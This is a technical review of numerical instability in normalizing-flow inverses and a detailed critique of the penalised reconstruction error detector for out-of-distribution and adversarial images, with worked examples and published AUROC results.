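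The affine layers of Real NVP and Glow compute y₂ = x₂ · g(s(x₁)) + t(x₁), where g turns the output of s into a non-zero scale factor. The inverse divides by that factor, so small factors magnify errors. Many implementations use a sigmoid for g, which gives values between 0 and 1 that can be arbitrarily close to 0. Behrmann and colleagues tried restricting g to values between 0.5 and 1, so that the division can at most double an error in each layer.

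That helps, but it doesn't give a global bound. Suppose the scale factor is exp(x₁) and t is zero. The inverse is then x₂ = y₂ · exp(−y₁), and at y₁ = 0 its slope with respect to y₁ is −y₂, so a small error in y₁ grows a thousandfold when y₂ is 1000. Since y₂ can be arbitrarily large, no constant bounds this growth over the whole space. The same happens with any scale factor that varies with x₁, including the restricted sigmoid.

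Residual Flows, the ResFlow family, use layers of the form f(x) = x + r(x) and constrain the network r during training so that its Lipschitz constant stays below some κ < 1. Take two points a and b. The term r can bring them closer together by at most κ‖a − b‖, so

‖f(a) − f(b)‖ ≥ (1 − κ) · ‖a − b‖

and the inverse of the layer stretches distances by at most 1/(1 − κ). For κ = 0.8 that is a factor of 5, and for κ = 0.98 it is 50.

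These bounds multiply across layers. A hundred residual layers with κ = 0.8 have an inverse bound of 5¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁷⁰, which is finite but too large to guarantee anything useful in single precision. Behrmann and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds tend to be loose and that their numerical values are rarely useful, so the practical case for Residual Flows rests on their measured errors.

Other parts of a flow also affect reconstruction. Glow mixes channels with a learned matrix, and undoing the mixing magnifies errors if that matrix is close to singular. When Behrmann and colleagues trained invertible networks with additive layers to classify CIFAR-10 images, the reconstruction error was 0.00011 when a fixed shuffle mixed the channels and 0.043 when a learned matrix did.

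### Why training protects only familiar inputs

A flow's training objective happens to favour a stable inverse. The log-determinant is the sum of log σᵢ, where the singular values σᵢ are the factors by which f stretches or shrinks distances along different directions. Doubling σ from 0.01 to 0.02 raises this sum as much as doubling it from 100 to 200, so the objective strongly favours enlarging the very small factors that make the inverse explode. The Gaussian term penalises large latent vectors, which discourages very large factors.

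The classifiers can be used to test this explanation because ordinary classifier training does not include the flow objective. After such training, one classifier with affine layers and learned mixing had a smallest singular value of 1.9 × 10⁻¹² and infinite reconstruction error. When Behrmann and colleagues added the flow objective with a weight of only 10⁻⁵, the smallest singular value rose to 0.035 and the error fell to 0.0013. Accuracy did not decrease (89.7%, against 89.1% before).

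But training evaluates the objective only at the training data. To see what happens elsewhere, the group trained three flows on points from a checkerboard whose squares lie between −4 and 4 in both directions. Outside that area, the flow with ordinary affine layers became non-invertible. The flow with restricted scaling was more stable but still failed in places. A Residual Flow had low errors everywhere.

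*On the Robustness of Normalizing Flows for Inverse Problems in Imaging* (2022) restates the finding as a proposition that, for a flow with affine coupling layers, many out-of-distribution inputs have reconstructions containing far larger values than the inputs do. The argument does not show that this happens for every out-of-distribution input.

Reconstruction can also fail on familiar inputs. An affine flow trained on celebrity faces produced images with undefined pixels when Behrmann and colleagues gave it latent vectors sampled from its own Gaussian. They also searched for badly reconstructed inputs and found some within the rounding range of training images. The likelihood does not reveal this instability. On CIFAR-10 test images, flows with additive, affine and restricted affine layers scored 3.55, 3.51 and 3.50 bits per dimension, but only the ordinary affine flow was unstable on its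 own samples.

### Gaps and holes in the data

Large Lipschitz constants can arise from the shape of the data as well as from particular layers. A Gaussian has no gaps or holes, and a flow can't create any because it deforms the Gaussian continuously and invertibly. If the data form separate clusters, the flow can only approximate the gaps between them by stretching the Gaussian.

Suppose the data are single numbers, half of them between −2 and −1 and half between 1 and 2. The inverse maps an unbroken line of latent values onto the data line, so some latent values must land in the empty gap between −1 and 1. If the flow gives the gap a probability of 0.001, those latent values form an interval around zero about 0.0025 wide, because the Gaussian density there is about 0.4. The inverse must stretch this interval 800-fold to fill the gap, which is 2 wide. Reducing the gap's probability to one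 in a million raises the stretch to 800,000-fold.

Cornish, Caterini and colleagues (2019) proved a general version in *Relaxing Bijectivity Constraints with Continuously Indexed Normalising Flows*. They used the bi-Lipschitz constant, which is the larger of the Lipschitz constants of the flow and its inverse. Suppose no continuous map with a continuous inverse turns the region containing the latent distribution into the region containing the data. Then a sequence of flows can approach the data distribution only if this constant grows without limit. A corollary covers data distributions that have a little density everywhere but are close to a distribution of this kind, which is probably more realistic for photographs.

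The theorem implies that a flow with a tightly bounded constant can't closely fit data with gaps. In two dimensions, a ten-layer Residual Flow visibly assigned probability to regions with no data. A hundred layers did better because the added depth loosens the bound. Cornish and colleagues replaced the single invertible map with a continuous family of them, which improved the fit but gave up exact likelihoods.

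The one-dimensional example looks more encouraging for detection than the theorem does, because its extreme stretching happens exactly where there are no training data. The theorem doesn't establish where the stretching happens, and it would also hold if only the forward map had the huge constant.

### Measured errors on eight datasets

Behrmann and colleagues measured how well a Glow and a Residual Flow, both trained on CIFAR-10, reconstructed images from eight datasets. Three of these are pure noise, with values drawn from a uniform distribution, a Gaussian distribution or, for Rademacher noise, just two possible values. Texture, Places and TinyImageNet are collections of photographs. The errors are mean L2 distances, and for Glow they exclude images whose reconstructions were infinite.

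| Dataset | Glow: infinite | Glow: mean error of the rest | Residual Flow: mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0.000063 | 0.029 |
| SVHN | 0% | 0.000055 | 0.073 |
| Texture | 37.0% | 0.078 | 0.020 |
| Places | 24.9% | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| TinyImageNet | 38.9% | 0.16 | 0.035 |
| Uniform noise | 100% | – | 0.017 |
| Gaussian noise | 100% | – | 0.0072 |
| Rademacher noise | 100% | – | 0.0019 |

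Checking Glow's round-trip error for infinities would detect all the noise and between 24.9% and 38.9% of each photograph collection, without any tuning. The remaining photographs have a mean error more than a thousand times that of CIFAR-10, but a few extreme images could produce such a mean, so one can't calculate an AUROC from these figures.

House numbers are the exception, because Glow reconstructs them slightly better than CIFAR-10 images. A detector that flags inputs above a high threshold on round-trip error would therefore miss them, as likelihood does. Rounding is also unlikely to explain the likelihood paradox on this pair of datasets, since the flow maps house numbers to latent space and back accurately. On the other photograph collections, the flow is no longer invertible in practice, and Behrmann and colleagues argue that the change-of-variables formula then doesn't apply and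 the computed likelihood is meaningless.

The Residual Flow gives nearly the opposite ranking. House numbers have the largest error, Places images have about the same error as CIFAR-10, and all three kinds of noise have less. A detector that flagged inputs with high error under this flow would therefore be less likely to flag noise than images from the training distribution.

Part of the reason may be that a Residual Flow has no formula for its inverse. To solve y = x + r(x) for x, the computer starts with a guess x₀ and repeats

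xₖ₊₁ = y − r(xₖ)

Each pass multiplies the remaining error by at most κ. For κ = 0.98, five passes are only guaranteed to remove about 10% of the error, and guaranteeing a thousandfold reduction takes about 340. With a Residual Flow trained on faces, Behrmann and colleagues found visible errors after five passes that disappeared when they let the iteration converge. Such errors would occur even in exact arithmetic, and their size depends on how many passes the user runs. The CIFAR-10 error in the table is about 460 times Glow's, which is easier to explain by an unfinished iteration than by rounding.

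The number format can change the result just as much. Floating-point numbers are spaced more widely the further they are from zero, so adding t and then subtracting it may not return the original value. Fixed-point numbers are evenly spaced, so the subtraction undoes the addition exactly, as long as nothing overflows. Behrmann and colleagues, citing earlier work by Gomez and colleagues, note that additive coupling layers in fixed-point arithmetic are exactly invertible however unstable the network is. Such a flow could have the same likelihoods as its floating-point version, to within rounding, but its round-trip error would be zero for every input and so could not be used to detect out-of-distribution or adversarial ones.

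Round-trip error depends on the layers, the inversion method and the number format, as well as on the image and the learned density, so we can infer little about one flow from results for another. Any detector that uses this error has to be tested on the exact system that will run it.

### Usable densities from an unstable inverse

A flow can reconstruct its input badly and still give accurate densities, as Xu and Campbell (2023) found in *Embracing the chaos*. They studied flows that approximate probability distributions in statistics, mainly MixFlows, which apply one map up to thousands of times and average the results. They ran each flow in 64-bit arithmetic and again in 2048-bit arithmetic, which they treated as exact. The distance between the two paths grew exponentially, and in two synthetic examples it was as large as the target distribution after fewer than a hundred steps. Yet averages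 computed from the samples were off by only about 1%, and log-densities by 0.1% to 1%.

Shadowing, an idea from dynamical systems theory, has been used to explain why a flow's computed density can be nearly correct despite numerical error. The computed path soon leaves the exact path that starts at x, but there is often another starting point s, very close to x, whose exact path stays within a small distance ε of the computed one throughout. The computed density is then nearly the correct density of s, and also of x if the density changes smoothly.

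In the coupling example with a scale of 0.1, each inverse step multiplies existing errors by ten, so after eight steps a tiny rounding error has grown large enough to make the reconstruction useless. Because errors grow this quickly, a tiny change to the starting point is enough to make an exact path follow the computed one. By Xu and Campbell's formula for scaling maps, ε here is about 0.22 times the rounding error of a single step, however many steps there are. The computed path is therefore almost exactly the path of a neighbouring latent vector.

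In their main experiments, ε stayed below 10⁻¹⁰ for flows of more than a thousand steps. These experiments used statistical models in double precision, not image flows. Shadowing requires a small error at every step, so it doesn't apply to a Glow model that returns infinities. It does weaken the argument that a large round-trip error makes a likelihood meaningless, because the error shows that the inverse is sensitive near the input, but not whether the density there is accurate.

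### Inversion in newer flows

The strongest recent image flows belong to the TarFlow family, which began with work by Zhai and colleagues in 2024. TarFlow cuts an image into patches and uses a transformer, the architecture behind language models, to predict a shift μ and a scale σ for each patch from the patches before it. *STARFlow* (2025), which extends the design to high-resolution images, gives the layer and its inverse as

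z_d = (x_d − μ(x_<d)) / σ(x_<d)
x_d = μ(x_<d) + σ(x_<d) · z_d

where x_<d stands for everything before position d. This is again an affine layer whose scale depends on the data, so the argument against a global bound carries over. An error in an early patch also changes the shift and scale of every later one. The scale is an exponential, and e⁸⁹ already exceeds the largest single-precision number.

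Inverting a TarFlow layer patch by patch is slow, so Liu and Qin (2025), in *Accelerate TarFlow Sampling with GS-Jacobi Iteration*, guess all the patches at once and refine them together. With N patches and exact arithmetic, this reaches the correct answer in at most N − 1 passes. In practice, success also depends on the starting guess. For one block of a model trained on 64 × 64 pixel images, starting from the block's own input left the first pass a distance of about 540,000 from the correct answer, and image generation collapsed. Starting from zeros in all but the first patch reduced that distance to 9.9. The weights and the latent vector were the same in both cases, so a round-trip error measured this way could reflect the starting guess more than the image.

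*Normalizing Flow Maps* (Ruscio, Hitge and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers of current flows of this kind deal with instability by adding noise to the training images, which smooths the data distribution. They then remove the noise from generated images in a separate step outside the invertible map. When Ruscio and colleagues trained a TarFlow variant on clean CIFAR-10 images, it stayed invertible but generated much worse images. Its FID, a measure of the distance between generated and real images, was 40.8, compared with 6.6 when trained with noise.

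Ruscio and colleagues also trained a flow by regression to follow the path between noise and data. It had the best image quality of their CIFAR-10 flows but tended to become non-invertible in practice. To keep it invertible, they had to reduce the noise gradually during training and use double precision afterwards. This fits the trade-off that Cornish and colleagues derived, though Ruscio and colleagues did not measure Lipschitz constants to check it.

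Flow matching, the method behind many recent image generators, trains continuous flows like the one in the speech experiment. The exact path between noise and data is reversible, but a computer approximates it in finite steps, which may not reverse exactly. Suppose the velocity at x is x. Starting from 1, a step of length 0.1 reaches 1.1. The step back uses the velocity at 1.1, which is 1.1, so it reaches 1.1 − 0.11 = 0.99 instead of 1. Ten steps forward and ten back return 0.904, and a hundred steps of length 0.01 each way return 0.990. The error comes from the finite steps and would occur even without rounding. *Root-Selecting Fixed-Point Inversion for Rectified Flows via Trajectory Straightness* (2026) points out that running the solver backwards in this way is exact only in special cases, such as a constant velocity.

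How much this error grows depends on the velocity field. *Start Right, Arrive Right* (2026), which inverts flow-matching models that control robots, lists the step size, the curvature of the field and its local Lipschitz constant as factors. In *SteerFlow* (2026), a paper on image editing, the bound on the inversion error grows by a factor of 1 + LΔt per step of length Δt, where L is the Lipschitz constant. If L = 5, the bound grows by a factor of about 150 over a path of length 1, even when the steps are very small. Smaller steps still help because they make each new error smaller.

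Zhang, Mao and colleagues connect these errors to gaps in the data in *Instability in Diffusion ODEs* (2025). A generator must preserve probability, so when it maps part of the Gaussian into a region of much lower density, it must spread that part over a larger volume. This stretching magnifies any error in the latent vector. They found that in the widely used image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, images with more stretching had larger reconstruction errors.

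They also prove that, under their assumptions, the probability of such instability approaches one as the number of dimensions grows. The proof keeps the number of training images constant as the dimension increases and treats every arrangement of pixels as a possible real image, so it doesn't give an error rate for actual photographs. The correlation is better evidence that inputs in sparse regions reconstruct badly. But it also means that an ordinary photograph may reconstruct badly if the generator assigns it low density.

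The newest fast generators replace the many small steps with one or a few large ones, and learn each jump directly. *Efficient Regression-Based Training of Normalizing Flows for Boltzmann Generators* (2025) notes that one such family, shortcut models, is invertible only once training has fully converged. *FALCON* (2025), which uses jumps of this kind to sample the shapes of molecules, adds a term to the training objective that rewards invertibility. *Bridging Stochastic Flow Maps and Boltzmann Generators with Normalizing Flows* (Grenioux, OuYang and Wu, 2026) notes that *FALCON*'s likelihoods are still sensitive to how well the learned map can be inverted numerically. In these models, even a familiar input may be reconstructed poorly because training stopped too early.

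## How does the penalised reconstruction error detector score an input?

Osada and colleagues presented the penalised reconstruction error (PRE) detector at the computer-vision conference WACV in 2023. It uses a Glow model to map an image to a latent vector, moves the vector slightly, then maps it back to an image and scores the input by the reconstruction error. The detector moves the vector more when it lies further from the shell of radius √d, where samples from a d-dimensional Gaussian concentrate. An image can therefore score highly because the flow inverts badly near it, because its latent vector has an unusual length, or both.

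### The algorithm

The detector needs a trained flow f, a coefficient λ and a threshold τ. It scores an image x as follows:

1. Compute the latent vector z = f(x) and its length ‖z‖.
2. Compute the penalty ξ(z) = −sign(‖z‖ − √d) · ((‖z‖ − √d)/√d)².
3. Move z along its own direction: ẑ = z + λξ(z) · z/‖z‖.
4. Map the result back to an image, f⁻¹(ẑ).
5. Compute the score R_ξ(x) = ‖x − f⁻¹(ẑ)‖, and flag x if it exceeds τ.

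The vector z/‖z‖ has length 1, so the shift has length λ|ξ(z)|. Because of the minus sign, a vector outside the shell moves inwards and a vector inside it moves outwards, which Osada and colleagues compare to an elastic force pulling towards the shell. Squaring the deviation makes the shift very small for small deviations and large for large ones.

For CIFAR-10, √d is 55.43 and λ is 50. PGD images with a budget of 8/256 have a median latent norm of 63.87. The relative deviation at that norm is (63.87 − 55.43)/55.43 ≈ 0.152, its square is 0.0232, and multiplying by 50 gives a shift of 1.16. An input with norm 56 gets a shift of 0.005. Because the deviation is squared, a deviation about 15 times as large produces a shift more than 200 times as large.

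| Flow trained on | √d | λ | Latent norm of the input | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 55.43 | 50 | 50 | 0.48 outwards |
| CIFAR-10 | 55.43 | 50 | 56 | 0.005 inwards |
| CIFAR-10 | 55.43 | 50 | 63.87 (median PGD image) | 1.16 inwards |
| TinyImageNet | 110.85 | 100 | 116.81 (median celebrity face) | 0.29 inwards |
| ILSVRC2012 | 387.98 | 100 | 396.42 | 0.05 inwards |

The last row has the same absolute deviation, 8.44, as the PGD image, but the shift is about 25 times smaller because the formula divides by √d before squaring. This may help explain why the penalty made little difference on ILSVRC2012. A larger λ would compensate, but it would also move the normal images more, and on ILSVRC2012 their norms were centred slightly above √d. Detection there got worse when Osada and colleagues raised λ to 500 or 1000. They chose λ by comparing detection scores on celebrity faces and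 weak PGD images, which requires some examples of anomalies.

The formula uses the theoretical shell, so the detector also needs a flow that maps its training data to that shell. If normal CIFAR-10 images had norms around 48, as can happen with a less well-fitted Glow, each would move by about 0.9, nearly as far as the median PGD image.

### What the shift adds to the score

The penalty is meant to make the reconstruction worse. It does not correct the latent vector, since the median PGD image only moves from 63.87 to 62.71. In a controlled experiment, Osada and colleagues moved the latent vectors of 1024 images inwards and outwards by up to 11 units. The reconstruction error grew in proportion to the size of the shift in both directions.

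Most of that error would occur even with exact arithmetic. Take the two-number flow that sent (0.5, 2) to (0.5, 1), and suppose that its networks return log 2 and −3 for every input. The latent vector has length 1.118, which is less than √2 ≈ 1.414. With λ = 1, the detector moves the vector outwards by 0.044, to about (0.520, 1.039). This maps back to (0.520, 2.020), so the score is 0.028, even though the round-trip error is exactly zero.

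For small shifts, then, the score combines the rounding error with

λ|ξ(z)| × (the factor by which f⁻¹ stretches distances along the direction of z)

Osada and colleagues describe the shift as a deliberate numerical error in z. It isn't a projection error, because the flow has learned no surface to project onto. Unlike the round-trip error, the shift doesn't depend on the number format. Moving from single to double precision makes each rounding error about 500 million times smaller, so the same detector could rely mostly on rounding in single precision and almost entirely on typicality in double precision.

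When ‖z‖ is close to √d, the penalty vanishes and only the round-trip error remains, as happened with the Carlini-Wagner images. Osada and colleagues split these images' 3072 latent coordinates into groups of 2688 and 384, following the way Glow sets coordinates aside at successive levels. The first group had larger norms than in normal images and the second had slightly smaller ones, so the deviations cancelled in the total norm. Osada and colleagues built their score on the unpenalised reconstruction because it still uses every coordinate of z.

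### Near the manifold: does a steep density make the inverse unstable?

Osada and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect larger round-trip errors for inputs just off the data manifold, where they expect most adversarial examples to lie. If real images lie on a thin surface, the density p(x) is very high on the surface and close to zero elsewhere, so it changes abruptly nearby. They infer that the inverse has a very large Lipschitz constant there and that, by the error bound, the reconstruction will be poor. On the surface itself, they expect the density to change more gently and the errors to be smaller.

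The last step claims too much, since a large upper bound allows a large error but doesn't guarantee one. The step from density to inverse is more doubtful. They cite Meng, Song and colleagues (2021), *Improved Autoregressive Modeling with Distribution Smoothing*, for it, but that paper discusses the Lipschitz constant of the density function, which measures how steeply p(x) rises and falls. The error bound depends instead on how far f⁻¹ stretches distances. Meng and colleagues do say that flows behave badly on steep densities, citing Cornish and colleagues.

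Their example is a thin ring, made by rotating a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.01 around the origin. Along a line outwards from the centre, the density is almost flat, then very steep at the ring's inner edge, flatter on the ring itself and steep again at its outer edge. The slope is greatest one standard deviation either side of radius 1. About a third of the ring's points lie further than that from radius 1, so even in this example a steep density does not distinguish off-manifold inputs from points on the ring.

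Osada and colleagues do not examine this step further. The objections that follow come from working through examples, not from a published critique.

Suppose the data form a straight strip in the plane, with a standard deviation of 1 along it and 0.01 across it. The flow z = (x₁, 100x₂) turns them exactly into a standard Gaussian. Its inverse shrinks distances across the strip by a factor of 100, so a rounding error of 10⁻⁷ in z₂ becomes an error of 10⁻⁹ in x₂. The inverse has a Lipschitz constant of 1 both on and off the strip. A thinner strip has a steeper density, but the flow's inverse shrinks rounding errors across it even more.

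Flows generally treat thin data this way. *A Linear Systems Theory of Normalizing Flows* (Feinman and Parthasarathy, 2019) showed that the local stretch factors of an optimal flow are the inverse standard deviations of the data in each direction. If the data have no width in some direction, training pushes one stretch factor of f towards infinity. *Principal Component Density Estimation for Scenario Generation Using Normalizing Flows* (2021) describes the same process in the generating direction, where training compresses the Gaussian towards the lower-dimensional surface and makes the Jacobian numerically singular.

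An exploding inverse comes from contraction in the forward direction. Behrmann and colleagues produced one by training a Glow model to map a two-dimensional Gaussian to targets that lay almost on a line. The inverse then mapped some points far outside the original data. A flow trained on thin data instead expands in the forward direction.

On photographs, too, the inverse contracts on average. Behrmann and colleagues' CIFAR-10 flow with restricted scaling scored 3.50 bits per dimension. That figure is for pixel values with 256 levels, so scaling the values to run from 0 to 1 gives a log-density of 8 − 3.50 = 4.50 bits per dimension. A latent vector of typical length contributes about −2.05 of this, which leaves 6.55 for the log-determinant. The flow therefore stretches distances by a factor of about 2^6.55 ≈ 94, as a geometric average over all directions, and the inverse shrinks them by the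 same factor. The inverse could still magnify errors badly in a few directions, but a steep density is no reason to expect this.

The conclusion could still be right for another reason. Suppose that across the strip the flow puts 99.9% of the probability in the narrow Gaussian and the other 0.1% in a wide one with standard deviation 1. In one dimension, the inverse stretches distances by a factor of p(z)/p(x). This factor is 0.01 in the middle of the strip but about 3.2 at a distance of 0.5 from it, where a small amount of probability is spread over a wide range. If the rounding errors in z were similar in both places, the round-trip error would be about 320 times larger off the strip than on it.

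Holes have a similar effect. A flow fitted to the ring must stretch a tiny latent region over the empty middle, as we would expect from Cornish and colleagues' theorem, but no comparable constraint applies just outside the outer edge. In both cases the error depends on how the flow fills regions with no training data, which the training objective hardly constrains.

The one piece of direct evidence for the original argument is a checkerboard experiment in which Behrmann and colleagues saw a faint grid of larger reconstruction errors along the edges of the squares, where the density jumps. Those edges also border gaps in the data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a steep density from the effect of a gap.

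The argument also assumes that the flow's density is near zero wherever real data are absent, which the likelihood paradox contradicts. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, place the images that cause the paradox on or near the surface the flow has learned, but off the surface the data occupy. Under a CIFAR-10 flow, the log-determinant is higher for house numbers than for CIFAR-10 images, so the inverse shrinks volumes more around house numbers. This fits the slightly smaller round-trip error that Behrmann and colleagues measured for house numbers, and it is the opposite of what the manifold argument predicts.

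### Far from the manifold: does a tiny probability cause rounding?

Random noise may lie so far from the data that the density is almost zero and nearly flat. Osada and colleagues accept that the inverse may not have a large Lipschitz constant there, and suggest a second source of reconstruction error. Such inputs tend to have atypical latent vectors, which are extremely improbable under the Gaussian. In their account, p(z) may then be so small that it has fewer significant digits, so rounding errors grow during the transformation.

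To show how improbable the vectors are, they use a Chernoff bound, a standard limit on the probability of extreme values:

Pr[‖z‖ > √(d(1 + ε))] ≤ exp(−dε²/8)

With d = 3072 and ε = 0.3236, the right side is 2⁻⁵⁸ and the radius on the left is 63.77. The median PGD norm is larger, at 63.87, so a Gaussian sample has a probability below 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ of reaching it. For celebrity faces under the TinyImageNet flow, the corresponding limit is 2⁻²⁶, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸.

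These calculations are correct and are good evidence that the inputs are atypical. But the link to rounding fails because the round trip, which runs the layers of f forwards and then backwards, never evaluates the Gaussian density p(z). The penalty uses the length of z, but not its probability. The paper doesn't address this problem.

The density p(z) is also too small to store even for normal images. For CIFAR-10, it is about 10⁻¹⁸⁹³ on the shell and about 10⁻²¹¹² at the median PGD norm, and even double precision would round both to zero. If a tiny p(z) spoiled reconstructions, it would therefore spoil those of normal images too. Software avoids the problem by computing log p(z), which is roughly −4359 on the shell and −4863 at the median PGD norm, both easy for a computer to represent. A vector well inside the shell is just as atypical as one outside it but has a higher density than normal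 images, so under the proposed mechanism, its rounding errors should be smaller than theirs.

Rounding depends on the size of the numbers that the computer handles. *Induced Numerical Instability* (2026), a paper on multimodal language models, gives a general bound on the error in computing a function f with Lipschitz constant L:

error ≤ L · ε‖x‖ + ε‖f(x)‖ + smaller terms

ε is the relative precision of the number format. The first term is the rounding error in the input, magnified by the function, and the second is the rounding error in the output. If only the second term mattered, a latent norm of 63.87 instead of 55.43 would raise the error by about 15%, too little to explain a failed reconstruction.

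Large numbers inside the network are a more plausible cause. Behrmann and colleagues mention that one part of a flow can produce very large values which the next part cancels. Around 10,000, neighbouring single-precision numbers are almost 0.001 apart, so a value of 0.0003 added to 10,000 is lost, and subtracting the 10,000 later does not recover it. The final latent vector could still have an ordinary length. An image unlike anything in training could easily produce these large values, because training never tuned the layers to keep their values small for such images. One could test this explanation by recording the largest value inside the flow for each image and checking whether it predicts the round-trip error better than ‖z‖ does.

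### A stabilised flow

Osada and colleagues restricted the scale factors in their coupling layers to between 0.5 and 1 to reduce Lipschitz constants. This is an odd choice because the detector's theory treats large Lipschitz constants as the signal, so the restriction should weaken that signal, though not remove it. The practical reason is that an unrestricted Glow can also break down on familiar images, which would cause false alarms.

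It is unknown whether the restriction helps detection on balance. The researchers also trained Glows with ordinary sigmoid scaling, clipped scaling and purely additive layers for one of the rival methods, but they report reconstruction errors only for the restricted version. They found that good detection required data augmentation, which for CIFAR-10 meant small random shifts and horizontal flips of the training images. According to *Normalizing Flow Maps*, combining a regression objective with a particular parametrisation of the network can make a flow numerically non-invertible. Both findings suggest that the score depends considerably on how the flow is trained, as well as on the input's position relative to the manifold.

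### Why not use a variational autoencoder?

Osada and colleagues rejected the variational autoencoder, which also has a Gaussian latent space and returns a reconstruction, for three reasons. It learns a lower-dimensional representation instead of an invertible map, so their argument about Lipschitz constants does not necessarily apply. Its reconstructions tend to be blurry even for familiar images. Its latent vectors follow the Gaussian only approximately, which makes ‖z‖ an unreliable measure of typicality.

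The first reason is only as strong as the argument it relies on. The blur is a more practical concern. A detailed photograph loses more to blurring than a plain one, so the score would partly measure complexity, as likelihood does. If blurring added the same error to every score, the ranking would not change. On typicality, the two models differ only in degree, because a trained flow's latent vectors are also only approximately Gaussian. The penalty would need recalibrating for either model if its normal inputs did not map to the shell. In their experiments, Osada and colleagues used an ordinary autoencoder for comparison rather than a variational one, because it reconstructs familiar images more accurately.

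## How well does the penalised detector work in the published tests?

In the tests that Osada and colleagues published, PRE had the highest average AUROC on both datasets where they compared it with rivals. Its AUROC was at least 92% on every kind of anomaly, while every rival fell well below that on at least one kind. These results are weaker than they look, mainly because a few per cent of normal images seem to get higher scores than most of the anomalies.

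### The tests and the rivals

Osada and colleagues trained separate Glow models on CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet (64 × 64 pixel photographs in 200 classes) and ILSVRC2012. Each test mixed 1024 randomly chosen normal images with 1024 anomalous images of one kind. Some anomalies came from other datasets. These were celebrity faces, LSUN scenes of bedrooms, living rooms and towers, and, for the CIFAR-10 model only, TinyImageNet images. The other anomalies were random noise and adversarial examples made with PGD and CW at two strengths each. They left out the LSUN scenes when testing the ILSVRC2012 model because ILSVRC2012 already contains rooms and towers.

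They compared PRE with nine other methods on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, but with none on ILSVRC2012. Four of the nine use the flow: WAIC, the background likelihood ratio, the complexity correction and the shell test. Another four use the classifier that the adversarial examples target:

- The top-class probability is the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel.
- Dropout uncertainty runs the classifier 30 times with a random fifth of its units switched off, and measures how much the output varies.
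- Feature squeezing smooths the image with a median filter and measures how much the output changes.
- Pairwise log-odds adds random noise to the image and measures how the gaps between class scores change.

The ninth is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder that compresses each image to 256 numbers. The table gives each method's average AUROC, in per cent, over eleven kinds of anomaly for CIFAR-10 and ten for TinyImageNet. Each method's worst result is beside its average.

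| Method | CIFAR-10: average | CIFAR-10: worst | TinyImageNet: average | TinyImageNet: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRE | 96.29 | 92.23 | 97.38 | 92.42 |
| Round-trip error alone | 94.86 | 91.66 | 79.89 | 46.68 |
| Feature squeezing | 89.47 | 72.47 | 42.57 | 16.86 |
| Shell test | 79.52 | 51.14 | 88.74 | 51.89 |
| Dropout uncertainty | 78.21 | 25.54 | 43.51 | 22.47 |
| Complexity correction | 71.77 | 5.03 | 64.98 | 39.83 |
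| WAIC | 70.79 | 41.82 | 60.08 | 11.92 |
| Top-class probability | 69.12 | 0.0 | 52.50 | 0.0 |
| Autoencoder | 66.21 | 7.83 | 46.04 | 14.92 |
| Pairwise log-odds | 65.56 | 24.26 | 49.46 | 15.04 |
| Background ratio | 41.07 | 0.61 | 62.25 | 0.0 |

Feature squeezing came closest to PRE on CIFAR-10 but was worse than chance on TinyImageNet, and the other three classifier-based methods also did much worse there than on CIFAR-10. Osada and colleagues attribute this to the classifier, whose accuracy on ordinary images was 95.9% on CIFAR-10 and 66.5% on TinyImageNet. PRE has an advantage here because a flow doesn't depend on the classifier. The ILSVRC2012 classifier was about as weak, at 67.6%, but no other methods were compared on that dataset, so we can't see whether the pattern holds.

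The autoencoder was near chance on both CW attacks and on weak PGD. Compressing an image into 256 numbers probably loses far more detail than these attacks change, so the attack barely affects the score. On TinyImageNet, the autoencoder also gave most faces lower errors than the normal photographs, with an AUROC of 14.92%.

### What the round trip and the penalty each contribute

The two parts of PRE detect different kinds of anomaly, as the separate results for each kind show. The first three columns of numbers are for the CIFAR-10 flow and the last three are for the TinyImageNet flow.

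| Anomaly | Shell test | Round trip | PRE | Shell test | Round trip | PRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity faces | 84.87 | 92.53 | 93.62 | 97.51 | 46.68 | 95.55 |
| TinyImageNet | 84.19 | 94.19 | 95.74 | – | – | – |
| Bedrooms | 90.39 | 95.92 | 97.43 | 98.78 | 61.97 | 99.01 |
| Living rooms | 91.36 | 95.83 | 97.52 | 99.36 | 62.26 | 99.46 |
| Towers | 89.68 | 94.35 | 95.88 | 98.68 | 59.51 | 97.37 |
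| PGD, budget 2/256 | 75.22 | 91.66 | 92.23 | 83.47 | 92.86 | 95.04 |
| PGD, budget 8/256 | 98.99 | 94.58 | 99.93 | 100.0 | 92.94 | 100.0 |
| CW, confidence 0 | 51.14 | 96.08 | 95.00 | 51.89 | 92.43 | 92.42 |
| CW, confidence 10 | 54.15 | 95.09 | 95.21 | 57.73 | 93.26 | 94.93 |
| Noise | 100.0 | 97.45 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.53 | 100.0 |
| Noise in 2 × 2 blocks | 54.80 | 95.80 | 96.64 | 100.0 | 98.45 | 100.0 |

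With the CIFAR-10 flow, nearly all of the detector's performance comes from round-trip error. The penalty raises the score by 1.4 points on average, mostly on strong PGD images and pure noise, whose latent vectors lie far from the shell. It lowers the score by about a point on CW images with confidence 0.

With the TinyImageNet flow, round-trip error alone scores below chance on faces (46.68%) and only a little above chance on bedrooms, living rooms and towers. The penalty raises the score for faces to 95.55%, and these four image sets account for about 92% of the penalty's total benefit on TinyImageNet. The shell test alone averages 98.6% on the four sets, slightly more than PRE's 97.8%, so PRE is in effect a typicality test there.

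PRE combines the shell test and the round trip, and on both CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet it does slightly better on average than using whichever of the two works better for each kind of anomaly. Choosing the better test each time would average 95.5% on CIFAR-10 and 97.3% on TinyImageNet, but it would require knowing the kind of anomaly in advance, and PRE does not require this. The researchers did not test simpler combinations, such as flagging an input when either score is high.

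The failure on TinyImageNet is a problem for the theory behind the detector. If inputs off the data manifold reconstruct badly, faces and bedrooms should reconstruct badly under all three flows. But on faces, round-trip error scored 92.53% with the CIFAR-10 flow, 94.65% with the ILSVRC2012 flow and only 46.68% with the TinyImageNet flow. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

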